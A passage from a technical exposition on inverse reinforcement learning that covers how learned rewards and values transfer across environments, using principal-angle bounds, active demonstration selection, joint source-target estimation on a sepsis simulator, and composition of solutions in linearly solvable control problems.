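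ln 0.2 + v₁ = ln 0.41 + 0.19v₂

ln 0.8 + 0.1v₁ = ln 0.59 + 0.1v₂

With unrounded probabilities, the solution is v₁ = 1.61 and v₂ = 4.68. These values give a reward of 0 for leaving and −0.062 for staying, neither of which had to be assumed.

This works with exact probabilities, but it can fail with estimates. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the learned reward can be completely wrong even when two environments meet the earlier yes-or-no condition, that a constant is the only shaping they have in common.

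Their example has two states, with rewards of 1 and 0. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the next state, so the expert chooses at random. In the second, one action in one state has a very small effect on the next state. The yes-or-no condition holds however small this effect is. But a learner could still recover the true reward with its sign reversed, because both experts look almost optimal under that reward too. In a third environment, where the agent's choice matters, a policy trained on the reversed reward loses 4.81 in total value.

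An angle can replace the condition. The shaping terms that are possible in one environment form a subspace, like a plane through the origin, and *principal angles* measure the tilt between two such subspaces. The smallest angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the constant functions. The second angle measures how well the two environments together separate the true reward from a shaped one. If the learned reward makes both experts optimal to within a small error, the upper bound on the loss in any new environment is proportional to that error divided by the squared sine of half the second angle. Reducing the angle from 60 to 6 degrees makes the bound about 90 times larger.

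A single environment can be enough if the new one is similar. The bound then depends on the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics, which is small when their transition probabilities are close. How far the claim about rewards holds therefore depends on how similar the dynamics are, much as it does for the warning by Osa and colleagues about value functions.

The bounds are far too loose to estimate the actual error. For the maximum-entropy model, one factor grows exponentially with the planning horizon. With γ = 0.9, rewards up to 1 and a temperature of 1, that factor alone is about 500 million. Still, experiments support the role of the angle. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour learned a reward from two experts on a windy grid, one with a north wind and one with an east wind, then tested it with a south wind and with no wind but the actions rearranged. When the training winds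 were stronger, the two training environments differed more and the reward transferred better.

### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

An expert's time is usually expensive, while a simulator is easy to change. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the learner choose the environment for each demonstration. They model the reward as a weighted sum of known features. For each available environment, they calculate how much the best policy would change after a small change in each combination of weights. Demonstrations in an environment, however many there are, can't reveal a change in weights that has no effect on behaviour there.

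The algorithm first takes the environments in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly selects the environment where a demonstration would add the most information. Villin and colleagues prove that after the first phase, the loss in the worst of the available environments falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. This rate doesn't depend on how many environments there are. An environment outside the set can have an additional error that more demonstrations don't reduce, from parts of the reward that affect behaviour there but in none of the training environments.

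In one experiment, the learner had ten random environments with 20 states and 5 actions each, and saw 100 demonstrations. Villin and colleagues then measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments. The table gives that loss multiplied by 100, for training sets that differed evenly from one another and for sets with an arbitrary mix of similar and different environments:

| Method | Evenly different | Arbitrary mix |
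|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Taking turns first, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Taking turns throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

The last two rows fit least well with the view that only rewards transfer. A reward learned in a single environment did worse in new environments than a plain copy of the expert's policy. In the evenly different sets, nearly all the improvement came from using several environments. In the arbitrary mix, actively choosing environments reduced the loss by more than going from one environment to taking turns among several did.

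In a second experiment with 100 mazes, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to reach the quality that taking turns reached with 100. The learner often chose mazes with no route to any goal. An expert in such a maze moves at random, which reveals that all the cells it can reach have the same reward.

The algorithms of Villin and colleagues and of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour both have an inner loop, which takes longer than usual because each candidate reward needs a forward solve for every environment in the data. The value-first equations for the two doors avoid the inner loop, but they are just as sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities when the environments are nearly alike.

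### Estimating the old reward and the new values together

Once the normalisation is settled, the obvious procedure is to estimate the reward in the old environment (the *source*) and then solve the forward problem in the new one (the *target*). Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) call this the modular approach in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The first stage follows GenPQR, and the second uses recorded transitions from the target, which do not have to come from an expert or include rewards.

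The first stage never fits its Bellman equation perfectly, and the second stage wrongly treats the remaining error as part of the reward. Hao and colleagues instead solve both equations as a single optimisation problem. The two approaches give the same answer with unlimited data, but the joint solution corrects for the remaining error in the source equation.

To see how the correction works, suppose the source equation is q = 1 + 0.9q, whose solution is q = 10, but the fit stops at 9.8. The right-hand side is then 9.82, so the equation is off by 0.02. Dividing 0.02 by 1 − 0.9 gives 0.2, the difference between the fit and the solution. The joint problem in effect adds this correction before the error reaches the target. It can't correct errors in the estimated source dynamics, because the correction relies on those dynamics. Hao and colleagues don't claim that the joint approach is better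 for every dataset, since it is a larger problem to solve.

They tested it on a sepsis simulator with 128 patient states and 8 combinations of treatments. The target had altered clinical dynamics, a different discount factor and a different temperature. Giving no treatment was the anchor action. There were 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes, each with 20 steps. At the lowest target temperature, 0.05, the average results were:

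| Measure | Modular | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in the target Q-function | 5.413 | 3.173 |
| Squared error in the target value function | 83.38 | 6.739 |
| Squared error in the reward | 5.632 | 4.756 |
| Loss from using the learned policy | 0.171 | 0.168 |

The error in the value function fell by 92%, but the policy improved by less than 2%. One likely reason is that an error shared by all the treatments in a state changes their estimated values but not which treatment is chosen. The joint approach would therefore help a hospital a lot in predicting how patients will fare, but very little in choosing treatments.

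A variant that started from the modular solution and learned a correction also had a policy loss of 0.168, but its squared error in the reward was 18.62, more than three times that of the modular solution. Two methods can therefore have the same policy loss in the target but very different reward errors, so tests of transfer need to measure both.

### Reusing values when the goal changes

Values have an advantage when the dynamics stay the same but the goal changes. In linearly solvable problems, solutions for different goals can be added together.

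A corridor has two cells, A and B, with an exit L to the left of A and an exit G to the right of B. The walker passively moves left or right with probability 1/2 each, and each cell costs ln 1.5. If only G is open, so that L has infinite final cost, the desirabilities are 1/8 in A and 3/8 in B. If only L is open, they are 3/8 and 1/8. If both exits are open with zero final cost, the desirabilities are the sums, 1/2 and 1/2. If leaving through L has a final cost of ln 2, the desirability of L is 1/2, so we add half of the solution for L to the solution for G and get 5/16 and 7/16. Neither combination requires solving the Bellman equation again.

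Solutions can be combined this way because the desirability function z appears linearly in the Bellman equation. Dvijotham and Todorov show that if the stored problems have final costs gₖ and a new problem has final cost −log Σₖ wₖ exp(−gₖ), the new desirability function is the sum of the stored ones with the same weights wₖ. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) requires that the problems share their passive dynamics and running cost, and that no weight be negative. One use is to solve several easy problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, then combine their solutions to solve a problem whose final cost has several separate minima, which no quadratic function can represent.

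Ordinary control problems don't have this property, as *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) points out. Suppose a driver at a fork can go left or right. If only the left road gives a reward of 1, the fork is worth 1, and the same is true if only the right road does. If both roads give a reward of 1, the fork is still worth 1, not 2, because the driver can take only one of them.

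One can also store the solutions for all possible goals at once. In the two-exit corridor, that takes a table of four numbers: 1/8 and 3/8 for G, and 3/8 and 1/8 for L. Researchers call such a table the *default representation*. *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, given the dynamics, it yields the optimal values for any set of rewards at the end states. Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025) extended it from tables to learned features in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. Piray and Daw (2021) propose in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* that the brain reuses a similar map, which lets it plan flexibly when goals change but biases it towards default behaviour.

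The expected feature totals from the economists' method, which reinforcement-learning researchers call *successor features*, allow a weaker kind of reuse in ordinary problems. Combining them with new reward weights immediately gives the old policy's value under the new reward, but not the value of the new best policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that this kind of transfer also assumes that the tasks share their dynamics.

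A user of OptV could therefore get the values for a third goal from two experts walking to different exits, without extracting a cost function. The experts would need to have the same running cost, and the final costs would have to be known, because behaviour alone doesn't determine the scale of each desirability function.

### Portable features and portable weights

When Levine and Koltun wrote that value-function bases are not portable across domains, they were talking about the features. Osa and colleagues were talking about the learned function, which depends on the weights as well. The sticky corridor separates the two:

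| Basis | Features, original corridor | Features, sticky corridor | Weights, original corridor | Weights, sticky corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant cost feature | 1 in each cell | 1 in each cell | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| One value feature per cell | 1 in its own cell | 1 in its own cell | 1.61 and 0.92 | 2.08 and 0.98 |
| Expected number of steps to the goal | 3 from A, 1.5 from B | 3.375 from A, 1.375 from B | 0.41 | 0.41 |

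The constant cost feature and its weight both carry over. The value features in the second row also carry over, because they only identify the cell, but their weights have to be learned again. The expected number of steps is an expected feature total, so its weight carries over, but the feature has to be recalculated, which requires the new best policy and therefore a forward solve. The value in that feature's row also includes the expected control cost, which has no unknown weight.

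So Levine and Koltun's objection applies to value features tuned to one environment, such as OptVA's bumps or a feature for the detour around a particular wall, but not to generic ones like straight-line distance, which only need new weights. Reward features can be tied to one place too. The 25 Gaussians in Levine and Koltun's own navigation test sat at fixed points on a plane, and they would be useless on a plane with the peak and the pits somewhere else until someone learned new weights.
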